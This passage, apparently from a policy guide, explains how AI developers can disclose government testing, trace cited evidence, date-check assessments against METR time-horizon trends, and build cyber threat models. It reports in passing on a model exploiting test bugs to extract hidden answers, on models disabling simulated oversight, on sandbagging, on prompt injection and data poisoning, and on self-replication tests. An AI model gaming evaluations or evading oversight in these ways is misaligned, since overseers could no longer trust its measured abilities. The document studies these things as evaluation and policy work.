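A company can usually tell the public that the government examined its model. Forlini (2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The framework's nondisclosure terms, which outsiders don't know, may restrict what else a participant can reveal. As far as the terms allow, a useful system card would state which version of the model officials saw, how long they had access, what subjects they tested, and anything the company changed as a result.

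Such an entry might read: "We gave the US government access to a near-final version of this model for 21 days. Officials tested its cyber capabilities. We strengthened one safeguard afterwards. We are not allowed to publish their results, and our conclusions about biological risk do not depend on them."

The company should not write that its model "passed" or that the government "approved" it, because the order sets up a measurement of capability and no approval process. Falling below the threshold would mean only that the model was less able at hacking than the level the NSA had chosen, and exceeding it would not show whether the company's safeguards work.

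Secret information can improve the public part of an assessment. Suppose officials tell a company privately that one kind of network intrusion worries them most. The company could add an unclassified test of its model's ability to carry out that kind of intrusion and publish the result, if the officials agreed that the choice of test revealed nothing secret. Readers could examine the test and the score, though not the reason the company chose that test. This is much better than a statement that the company "considered classified information", which gives readers nothing to examine.

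A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its own safety framework, which it might be unable to do lawfully if the document contained American secrets. Keeping the secret material in a separate document would avoid the conflict. Conner also says it is an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect UK AISI, whose public reports are now among the main alternatives to CAISI's.

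### What an outside judge can ask for

A reviewer without a security clearance can't read the evidence but can ask for an account of what is missing. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) shows how. Besides the records, it asked for an index giving the grounds for withholding each document. Where a document mixed secret and releasable material, it asked what proportion was secret and how that material was spread through the text. The Act applies to federal agencies and not to companies, but nothing prevents a reviewer from putting similar requests to a developer:

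- **What is withheld?** For each item, the developer can usually give its type, date, length and subject without revealing what it says.
- **Who decided to withhold it, and why?** A government's secrecy rules and a company's wish to protect its business are different reasons, and only one of them is outside the company's control.
- **Which conclusions depend on it?** If the developer's case for release still holds without the secret evidence, the reviewer can largely ignore it.
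- **Has anyone independent seen it?** An outside expert with a clearance could confirm that the public account is accurate.
- **How confident were the people who wrote it?** Officials may be able to release a confidence level even when they can't release the evidence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the outputs of AI entirely on "institutional faith". A reviewer can apply the same standard to secret evidence, but should apply it more strictly when a developer uses that evidence to play down a danger. If a developer says that a classified briefing led it to add safeguards, outsiders lose little by believing it, since a false claim would leave the model somewhat safer than necessary. If it says that a classified briefing showed a danger to be smaller than the public evidence suggests, and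 releases the model on that basis, a mistake could cause serious harm. The reviewer should judge that release on the public evidence alone, unless someone independent has read the briefing and agrees.

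## Tracing a government claim back to its original evidence

Anyone can look up published evidence, but it is easy to count it twice. For example, a developer might test its model and report the result, and a government assessment might cite that report. If the developer then cites the assessment as outside support, it is citing its own test result. Readers may think that two groups tested the model when only one did.

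The first two steps are well documented. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) cites developers' system cards throughout its section on biological and chemical weapons. The last step, in which a developer cites the report, is harder to find. A search of four large developers' safety frameworks found no citation of it, though their system cards may contain one. Even without such a citation, a reviewer can create the same circularity by treating a system card and the report as independent sources.

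### Why double counting matters

Suppose that 50 out of 100 models would help a novice make a weapon, and that a developer's test gives the right answer four times out of five. Then 10 of the 50 dangerous models pass by mistake, along with 40 of the 50 harmless ones, so a model that has passed has a 10 in 50, or 20%, chance of being dangerous.

Suppose another group then tests the models that passed, with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes. Of the 10 dangerous models, 2 pass, as do 32 of the 40 harmless ones. A model that has passed both tests has a 2 in 34 chance of being dangerous, or about 6%.

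If the second source is a government report that cites the first test, nobody has done new testing and the chance is still 20%. A reviewer who mistook the report for a separate test would put the chance at 6%. The same mistake can also exaggerate a danger, because a warning seems better supported each time another document repeats it.

Real cases are often less clear-cut. A government may have examined a test's methods before citing it, which adds some support for the result, though much less than a new test would. Two developers' tests may also be less independent than they look. If both companies use the same questions, a flaw in those questions will distort both results.

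### How to trace a claim

1. **Find the claim in the main text.** The executive summary of the 2026 report has no references, and summaries often drop qualifications.
2. **Follow the reference.** If the cited document cites another one, keep going until you reach the document that describes the original measurement.
3. **Note who ran it.** The publisher isn't always the tester. A company may have hired a contractor, or lent its model to a university.
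4. **Note who paid.** A funder can influence which questions researchers ask, even if it leaves the results alone.
5. **Ask whether anyone else could repeat it.** They would need the same version of the model and the same tasks, and for some biological work they would also need legal permission.
6. **Group the sources.** Give each original measurement one entry, and list under it every document that repeats the result.

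### Three claims in the 2026 report

#### Developers added safeguards

According to the executive summary, multiple developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The main text repeats this claim and cites five references. Anthropic published two of them, OpenAI two and Google one, each about its own models. The claim therefore rests on three companies' accounts of their own models.

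The companies' reasons also differed. OpenAI described its safeguards as precautionary because it had no "definitive evidence" of the danger. Anthropic had not found such evidence for Claude Opus 4 either, but could not rule out that further testing would produce it. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early-warning alert under the company's framework. The executive summary combines all this into one sentence.

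The companies are the right source for what they decided and why, but their decisions don't establish that any of the models can help a novice make a weapon. A developer that cited this passage to support the statement "an international report found that AI models help novices make weapons" would be presenting three companies' uncertainty as a scientific finding.

#### A model gave substantial help

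The report's main evidence that models give practical help towards a biological weapon is what Bengio and colleagues call "a recently published real-world uplift study". They don't name the publisher in that sentence, but the reference leads to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The section cites that card eight times. It is one of five references for the claim about safeguards, one of four sources for a chart comparing models with experts, and one of three references for a later statement that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" point to models providing more help than the internet does. The card reports several tests, so the citations do not all refer to the same measurement. But the tests all come from one company, and a reader who counted the citations would think the evidence was much broader than it is.

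Outsiders would find the study hard to repeat because they would need a version of the model without its safeguards, which only Anthropic could supply. Another study of novices would be a new measurement, but an industry consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, funded it, and its results were not yet available when the 2026 report was written.

The finding that OpenAI's o3 beat most experts on virology procedures comes instead from a paper by Jasper Götting and eight co-authors, which the report does not classify as industry research. The paper is more independent than Anthropic's study, but it measures what a model knows. Anthropic's study measured how much a model helps people, which is the more important question.

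#### AI automated most of an attack

The report states that an attacker automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Its only source for this figure is Anthropic's own account of how someone misused its models. Nobody can repeat the attack to check the figure, and Anthropic probably has the only full record of what its models did. The figure also depends on how Anthropic measured "effort", which the report doesn't explain.

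The 77% figure for planted software flaws is much easier to check. It comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The references are DARPA's announcement and a technical paper on a system called ATLANTIS. The organisers knew where the flaws were, so they could score the entrants without relying on the entrants' claims about their own products.

Tracing this figure also reveals a probable mistake. The cyber section's opening summary adds that the result placed the AI agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The main text gives no source for that ranking, and it describes the DARPA finalists as using AI systems. The ranking probably comes from a different contest, so a developer should leave it out.

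The references identify publishers more clearly than funders, so the entries under "who paid" are partly inferences.

| Claim | Who ran the original work | Who paid | Could others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could not rule out misuse | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or testers they chose | Presumably the same companies | Only in part, since the released models have safeguards |
| A model gave substantial help with weapon-related tasks | Anthropic, or testers it chose | Presumably Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's cooperation |
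| AI automated 80–90% of an intrusion | Anthropic, from its own records | Presumably Anthropic | No, but someone else could examine the records |
| AI found 77% of planted flaws | DARPA's organisers | Presumably the US government | Yes, with the same programs and a comparable system |

### What the asterisks show

The report's reference list helps with tracing because it marks "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues use this term for papers that a for-profit AI company published, or where more than half of the authors are affiliated with one.

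| Section | References | Marked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation | 109 | 17 | 16% |
| Cyberattacks | 92 | 32 | 35% |
| Biological and chemical risks | 81 | 18 | 22% |
| All four misuse sections | 330 | 66 | 20% |
| Loss of control | 81 | 14 | 17% |

The total for misuse is smaller than the sum of its four sections because some references appear in more than one.

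About four in five references carry no mark, so it would be unfair to call the report a summary of what companies say about themselves. Outside researchers produced some of the main laboratory results on loss of control. For example, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research ran the experiment in which models disabled simulated oversight.

But the count gives a background article on drug discovery the same weight as an uplift study. In the biology section, the marked references support many of the most important claims. They include all five references on added safeguards, the only reference for the study that found substantial help, and all four sources for the chart comparing models with experts. A developer that relies on one of these claims should check its references, because the section average is a poor guide to any single claim.

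The mark also covers companies with very different interests. In the cyber section, it appears on reports by CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Zscaler and Check Point, which sell protection against attacks. A company that sells AI models may want to understate a danger, while a security company may benefit if its customers are worried.

An unmarked reference may not be independent either. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* has no asterisk, though it appears on Anthropic's website. Two Frontier Model Forum publications also have none, perhaps because a consortium isn't a for-profit company. The definition also leaves out funding, so a university study that a developer paid for would not need a mark.

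Government assessments can overlap with one another too. The International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control cites the UK's 2023 discussion paper as one of its sources on the concern's long history. Bengio, who chairs the report, was also one of the discussion paper's reviewers. A developer that cites both documents on loss of control shouldn't present them as entirely separate assessments.

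### Reviewers who worked for developers

The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 report include eight of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Three of them had the chance to comment on a biology section that describes their own tests. The report also names about 70 informal reviewers without listing their employers.

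The UK government named eight reviewers of its discussion paper but likewise left out their employers, so readers have to look them up. One was Paul Christiano, whom Transformer describes as OpenAI's former model alignment lead and who has since become head of AI safety at CAISI. His career shows how hard it is to separate governments completely from AI developers, since many people who know how to test these models learned at the companies that build them.

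Reviewing a document matters less than supplying its evidence, because a company's reviewer can correct an error or press for softer wording but can't add a test result that doesn't exist. The effect of a company's review would be easier to judge if the comments were public, but neither document includes them.

This kind of overlap also occurs outside companies. Götting and two of his co-authors on the virology paper informally reviewed the report that cites it. This is common in a small field, where the people best able to judge a passage are often those who did the research.

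### Why leave developers' evidence in?

Developers have evidence that nobody else has, including results from unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and records of how people misuse their products. An assessment without this evidence would be more independent but probably less accurate.

In the biology section, Bengio and colleagues cite three uplift studies with results, one by Anthropic and two earlier ones by OpenAI and RAND. Without the marked references, only RAND's would remain. Neither of the earlier studies found much effect, so the assessment would become more reassuring only because it omitted the newest evidence.

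The cyber section would lose even more. Its statement that groups linked to nation states use AI to improve their hacking has four references, two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic. Outside researchers can't see what these groups type into a company's chatbot.

Developers also publish some results that don't suit them. The report's example of a system that solved nothing in a professional hacking contest comes from Anthropic's account of its own model. The uplift studies by OpenAI and Anthropic also support different conclusions.

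A company's warning about its own model deserves more trust than its reassurance, because the warning may oblige the company to add costly safeguards. But readers shouldn't exaggerate the difference, since a warning can also advertise how powerful the model is or make the company look responsible.

The best approach is to keep the developers' evidence, label it, and look for someone who has repeated the work. Repetition can change the answer considerably. Outsiders have reportedly got better hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests found, by surrounding the models with better software. XBOW, a company with its own hacking agent, reported that its software doubled GPT-5's performance. XBOW has a product to promote, so its result also needs a caveat, but it is still a separate measurement from OpenAI's.

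Outsiders can repeat a test only if the developer describes it properly, but developers report biological and chemical tests in varying detail. Researchers have proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for these tests that would make claims easier to trace if companies adopted it.

### What government testing can add

Government testing can avoid this circularity because someone other than the developer does the measuring. One example in the loss of control section is RepliBench, a set of tests by UK AISI of the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help. UK AISI gave the same tasks to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, so readers can compare the results directly, which they usually can't do with two companies' system cards. Both models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other tasks were more mixed. UK AISI isn't entirely separate from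 the report, since its staff work in the secretariat, but it doesn't sell either model.

CAISI has tested models without needing their developer's help. For example, NIST lists CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The developer could not restrict the test, and anyone with the same tasks and enough computing power could repeat it. Repeating it is especially valuable because CAISI, whose job includes assessing rival countries' models, is independent of DeepSeek but not neutral.

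Closed models are harder because the government needs the developer's permission to test them, which CAISI gets through voluntary agreements. According to Transformer, these covered xAI, Google and Microsoft by May 2026, but the Commerce Department's description of them is no longer online. Without seeing the terms, outsiders can't tell which version of a model CAISI receives, how long it has to test it, or whether the company can object to publication.

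The most important term of a test is whether the company turns off the model's safeguards. Testing with them on measures how hard it is to misuse the model as released, while testing with them off measures what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole a copy. A developer could truthfully report that government testers found little danger even if the testers saw only the protected version.

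CAISI also has an agreement with the federal General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government is considering buying. This might eventually give testers more leverage, because the government can refuse to buy a model it hasn't been able to examine. But it would only help with models that companies want to sell to the government.

Even a single government test can be mistaken for two measurements if two institutes run it jointly and both publish the results. Under its earlier name, CAISI tested models jointly with UK AISI before the models were released, and the two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing.

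Who publishes the results also matters. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Some of UK AISI's findings on closed models appear in the developers' system cards, where each developer decides how much of the testing to describe. A reviewer should record such a finding as measured by UK AISI and published by the developer, then check whether UK AISI has released its own account. If a later government assessment cites the system card, the finding still belongs under the original entry for UK AISI's test.

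## Judging whether an assessment is out of date

A government assessment can contain some claims that become outdated within months and others that hold for years. In October 2023, the UK government observed that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, frequently got stuck in a loop. A companion paper predicted that terrorists planning sophisticated attacks would still depend on physical supply chains. Agents have improved a lot since then, but an attacker still has to get hold of materials. A developer therefore needs to date each claim it relies on rather than go by the age of the whole document.

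### What ages fast and what ages slowly

Claims about what models can do, such as test scores, comparisons with human experts, and judgements that something is not yet possible, go out of date fastest. Test scores become outdated gradually as new models do better, but a single counterexample can overturn a "not yet" judgement in a day. For example, the 2026 International AI Safety Report noted that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and within months AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

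Attackers' motives and the kinds of harm they cause change much more slowly. Annex B, the UK government's 2023 paper on generative AI, predicted that criminals would use the technology for scams, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues still lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as criminal uses. But a list of harms can be incomplete from the start. Annex B defined a threat as a malicious risk from an actor with intent, which leaves out an AI agent that breaks into a company during a test.

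Claims about physical bottlenecks also age slowly, but it is easy to misclassify a barrier as physical. Annex B grouped tacit knowledge with components and equipment, but by 2025 models could supply some of that knowledge. If better advice alone would remove a barrier, claims about it should be treated as fast-ageing.

### Finding the date the evidence stops

The date on a document is often much later than its evidence. The UK government's landing page for its frontier AI paper was last updated on 28 April 2025, but only to add a report on scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science gathered the evidence for Annex A between April and September 2023, finishing 19 months before that update. Annex B carries the same April 2025 date above forecasts "to 2025", so a hasty reader could think officials made those forecasts in 2025.

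The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, but some of its claims are based on older tests. Its list of key developments since the 2025 edition includes the claim that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Readers have to find the underlying measurement to tell how old that claim is.

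The likely source is METR's chart of "time horizons", which Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls a key reference for the report. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success. Task length here means the time people take, and the agent usually works several times faster.

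"Reliably" probably refers to the 80% horizon, because the 50% figures were already much longer than half an hour. In August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's finding that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR posted the Opus 4.5 result on 19 December, after the report's cut-off, so the half-hour claim is probably based on models from the summer and autumn of 2025.

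### Projecting the half-hour claim to December 2026

Growth from 10 minutes to 30 in a year is a factor of three. The number of doublings in that year is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, so each doubling took 12 ÷ 1.58 = 7.6 months. The report says "under" 10 minutes, so the true doubling time was a little shorter. If the trend continues, the task length after *t* months is:

*length now = length then × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)*

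The result depends on the starting date as well as the rate. The last column of the table uses the faster doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026 (as cited in Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

| Starting point | Projection for December 2026, doubling every 7.6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publication in February 2026, 30 minutes | 75 minutes | 3.4 hours |
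| Evidence cut-off at the start of December 2025, 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 5 hours |
| GPT-5's result in August 2025, 25 minutes | 1.8 hours | 9 hours |

Someone who started from the publication date would lose 15 minutes at the slower rate and more than an hour and a half at the faster one.

#### Comparing the projection with current measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post published on 20 November, gives METR's latest measurements. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He doesn't give a success rate, but METR's headline figures usually use a 50% success rate, so the work-week figure has to be converted before it can be compared with the half hour.

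GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and Opus 4.5's was nearly 11 times. If the newest models fall in the same range, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to roughly four to seven hours at 80%, or two and a half to five times the 90 minutes implied by the report's growth rate. About a year after the report's evidence ended, the half-hour claim was therefore too low by a factor of at least seven.

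This estimate is rough. METR warned in May that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a central estimate of five hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about two to nearly twelve hours.

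Equal multiples of task length can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to check how difficulty for an AI rises with human completion time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress sped up after the half-hour claim, even though the growth behind that claim took place in the easier range, which was a good reason to expect slower progress.

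Some models also cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so before calculating growth from two figures, a developer should check that cheating was counted the same way in both.

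#### The same models on ordinary work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated much shorter horizons from figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, he put the horizon on real work at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. A projection from benchmark scores had put the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. By Naam's measure, the half-hour claim would still be too high.

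Naam lists some objections to his comparison: the benchmark index he used may be poor, Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks staff handed over may have been impossible. But other evidence supports his conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

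The two sets of numbers measure different kinds of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, while office work depends on context and often has no clear right answer. Breaking into a computer system is closer to METR's tasks, because the attacker knows at once whether it worked. A developer should therefore assume that AI's hacking ability has grown at roughly the benchmark rate since an old assessment. Laboratory work and influence campaigns give slower and less certain feedback, so the software figures may overstate how much those abilities have improved. Where possible, the developer should use a measurement of the specific ability required in the threat model.

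Anyone projecting a trend should also give a range and take its upper end seriously. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, which is about the work-week figure from November. Cotra works at METR, so few people were better placed to make the forecast. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she already thought her forecast much too conservative.

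### How the UK's 2023 forecasts turned out

Annex B is the best of the UK papers to grade because its forecasts have a deadline and some have probability terms. The deadline is slightly ambiguous because Annex B mostly gives it as "to 2025" or "by 2025" but once as "over the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025. The grades below are based on the later deadline, the end of 2025.

In the table, "fell short" means the predicted change had not visibly happened by then, and "overtaken" means AI has advanced beyond the judgement. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence on open models and safeguards.

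| Forecast or judgement in Annex B | Stated likelihood | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development slows down | Unlikely | METR's measurements show no slowdown | Held |
| Open models become more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | In November 2025 they were still behind, by less than a year | Held |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | An attacker automated 80–90% of an intrusion in 2025; agents breached Hugging Face in 2026 | Held, then overtaken |
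| Prompt injection and data poisoning give attackers new openings | None | Both worked in repeated tests | Held |
| Supply chains still hinder sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists | Almost certain | No known attack contradicts it | Held, on public evidence |
| Criminals' use of AI makes scams, fraud and ransomware more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | Misuse is well documented, but data on how common it is remain limited | Partly held |
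| Political and social risks become as significant as digital ones | None | Evidence of real harm is much stronger for fraud and hacking | Fell short |
| AI is much less mature at finding software flaws than at phishing | None | AI found 77% of the planted flaws in a 2025 contest | Overtaken |
| Tacit knowledge remains a barrier to making weapons | None | Models could supply some of it by 2025 | Partly overtaken |
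| Synthetic media "could" be a large proportion of online content by 2026 | None | The annex doesn't define "large", and "could" is true either way | Impossible to grade |

The annex was most accurate about new weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in the material a model reads so that it ignores its safeguards. One crowd-sourced study recorded more than 60,000 successful prompt injection attacks. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model, whatever its size. The annex was also right that watermarks for AI-generated content were unreliable, since people could still remove or forge them in late 2025.

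The hacking forecast deserves only modest credit. "Unlikely" meant a 25–35% chance, so the UK government would have expected about one in three such forecasts to be wrong. A developer that read "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" as a lasting limit would have been badly mistaken by the following summer.

Annex A contains fewer dated predictions, but its descriptions of what models could do at the time are now badly out of date. It said models could fail at very simple mathematics problems, but by 2025 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also said future models might become able to tell testing from real use, and models were already showing this ability by early 2026.

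These results broadly fit the division between claims that age quickly and claims that age slowly. The UK government was mostly right about who would misuse AI and how, and its statements about skill aged worst. Ten graded claims are a small sample, and someone else might choose different ones. But a developer that still uses the 2023 papers can reasonably keep their lists of attackers and harms, and should replace every statement about what models can't do.

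### The evidence dilemma

Updating a claim requires new evidence, and good evidence takes time to gather. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warns that conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

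Developers have the same problem on a shorter timescale. A careful study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work might take a year from planning to publication. If task lengths double every 7.6 months, the newest models will handle tasks three times as long by the time the results appear, or ten times as long if the doubling time is 3.6 months. A reassuring result would be accurate for the model studied but could be quite wrong for the one on sale.

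Acting early has drawbacks, though. A safeguard that blocks questions about pathogens also blocks some legitimate biologists. Programmers and hackers largely rely on the same skills in a model, so a company can't simply remove them. A forecast can also mislead as badly as an old study. A company that restricted its model because of a projected 26.7-hour horizon would have acted on a large overestimate if the true figure for most work were 16 minutes.

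How much evidence a developer should wait for depends mainly on whether it can reverse the decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add or lift safeguards next month, depending on how a study turns out, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can undo some attempts to make open models forget dangerous knowledge. An old, uncertain warning should therefore count for more in a decision to release weights than in a decision about a hosted chatbot.

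### Ways to keep an assessment current

#### Shorter and more frequent reports

The International AI Safety Report's key updates are the most direct remedy for a slow annual cycle. The second update had a writing team of 13, compared with more than 30 for the full 2026 edition. It left the question of how society could withstand failures for the full report and covered only safeguards and risk management, so a developer with a question about biology would have found little new in it.

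The updates have also been irregular. The first came almost nine months after the January 2025 report, and the second followed within weeks. None appears to have come out since February 2026, a period in which the best time horizons rose from hours to about a week. A new update can also contain old evidence. The chart of prompt-injection attacks in the November 2025 update covers only models released by July. Producing updates mostly requires experts' time, which may be why the updates stopped once the team had to write and then present a full report.

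The UN panel has promised thematic briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports, the next of which is due to inform a meeting in May 2027. Its September brief on the Hugging Face breach shows that it can respond to an event within a few months. However, a brief on one incident is quick to write because it covers so little, and a developer has to work out which parts of the main report it changes.

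UK AISI publishes more often than either body, and its reports continue up to December 2026. Unlike the others, it tests models itself, so it can report a result without waiting for someone else's paper. Testing is also the most expensive remedy, because it requires testers, specialists and computing power as well as writers. When each test has a separate report, readers have to do work that a synthesis would do for them, such as deciding whether a result on one model contradicts an earlier result on another.

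#### Expiry dates

An assessment can also carry an expiry date, though this is useful only if someone acts on it. The UK government came close to setting one for Annex B when it limited the annex's forecasts to 2025, because AI was changing so quickly and experts didn't agree on how to measure it. But the annex is still online with no notice that its period has ended.

Expiry dates are easy to set and easy for a reviewer to check. Their main drawback is that a single date covers claims that go out of date at different rates. It would discard Annex B's sound list of criminal uses along with its outdated view of software flaws. It also leaves a developer with nothing if the government doesn't produce a replacement, as has happened with some US guidance. Separate dates for separate claims work better. A developer might recheck claims about what models can't do every four months, which is about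 one doubling at METR's latest rate, and claims about materials and equipment once a year.

By that standard, two of the first four months had passed before anyone outside the review process could read the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

#### Triggers for review

A trigger reopens an assessment when something happens, whatever the date. Suitable triggers for a developer include:

- the best measured time horizon, at the same success rate, reaches twice the figure in the assessment
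- a model passes a test that the assessment says no model can pass
- someone reports an incident of a kind that the assessment says has not occurred
- an open-weight model reaches a level at which developers had added safeguards to closed ones

The last trigger matters because the reviewer can estimate roughly when it will occur. Open models were less than a year behind closed ones in late 2025, so safeguards that a company added to a closed model then may have protected the public from a given ability for less than a year.

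Triggers waste less effort than fixed dates, but someone has to watch for them all year. They also depend on accurate measurement. METR changed its task suite in January 2026, and in March it corrected a mistake that had affected its results. Either change could set off a trigger when no model had improved, or keep one from going off when it should. Tests can also have too few hard tasks to measure stronger models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so a trigger set at 20 hours would have relied on very few tasks.

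The company usually chooses what triggers a new review, even though it would have to pay for the review and perhaps delay a release. It could pick a measure that changes slowly, such as success on its own employees' messiest tasks. A reviewer should ask for the trigger in writing before the next model is tested, and for a fixed review date in case the trigger is never met.

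## Turning a government assessment into a testable threat model

Even a current government judgement omits much of what a threat model needs. Cyberattacks are a good example of how a developer can fill in the rest, because most of the harm is financial, and security companies and police forces publish figures on past attacks.

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on 7 May 2025. The assessment forecasts how attackers will use AI to break into computer systems, but doesn't cover other uses, such as influence operations. It draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It gives no references, so a developer can't trace a judgement to its evidence.

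### What the probability words mean

The NCSC uses the same scale of probability words as the UK's 2023 annex on generative AI. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the probability range for each of the scale's seven terms.

| Term | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Everyone has AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
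| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Nothing in this assessment |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and tools |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals use AI more by 2027 |
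| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027 |

Analysts use words rather than numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The scale also discourages them from using "might", which implies a judgement without making it clear.

As in the 2023 annex, the percentages describe broad trends, not the chance that an attack succeeds. A developer can use an "almost certain" judgement to rule out a forecast of no change, but has to find the size of the change elsewhere. The NCSC gave no confidence ratings.

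### Choosing a judgement

The NCSC's judgement about known flaws is a good basis for a threat model. When a software company releases a fix, it also reveals the flaw, which exposes customers who haven't installed the fix. The NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and the first attacks had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It expected more attacks on systems without the fixes.

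Later evidence mostly supports this. The NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so this doesn't prove that the total number of attacks rose. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

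The NCSC has published a newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. A developer starting now should check the 2025 judgement against it. The attackers' aims are less likely to need revision, since the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change them fundamentally.

Many company thresholds would miss this danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that developers published in 2024 and 2025 and found that they put too much emphasis on novel attacks. Amazon's threshold involved discovering new, high-value flaws, and one of Meta's involved taking over a fully patched network. A model that helped criminals attack twice as many unpatched firms might not reach either threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold came closer to covering this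 danger because it included models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations.

### Putting numbers on it

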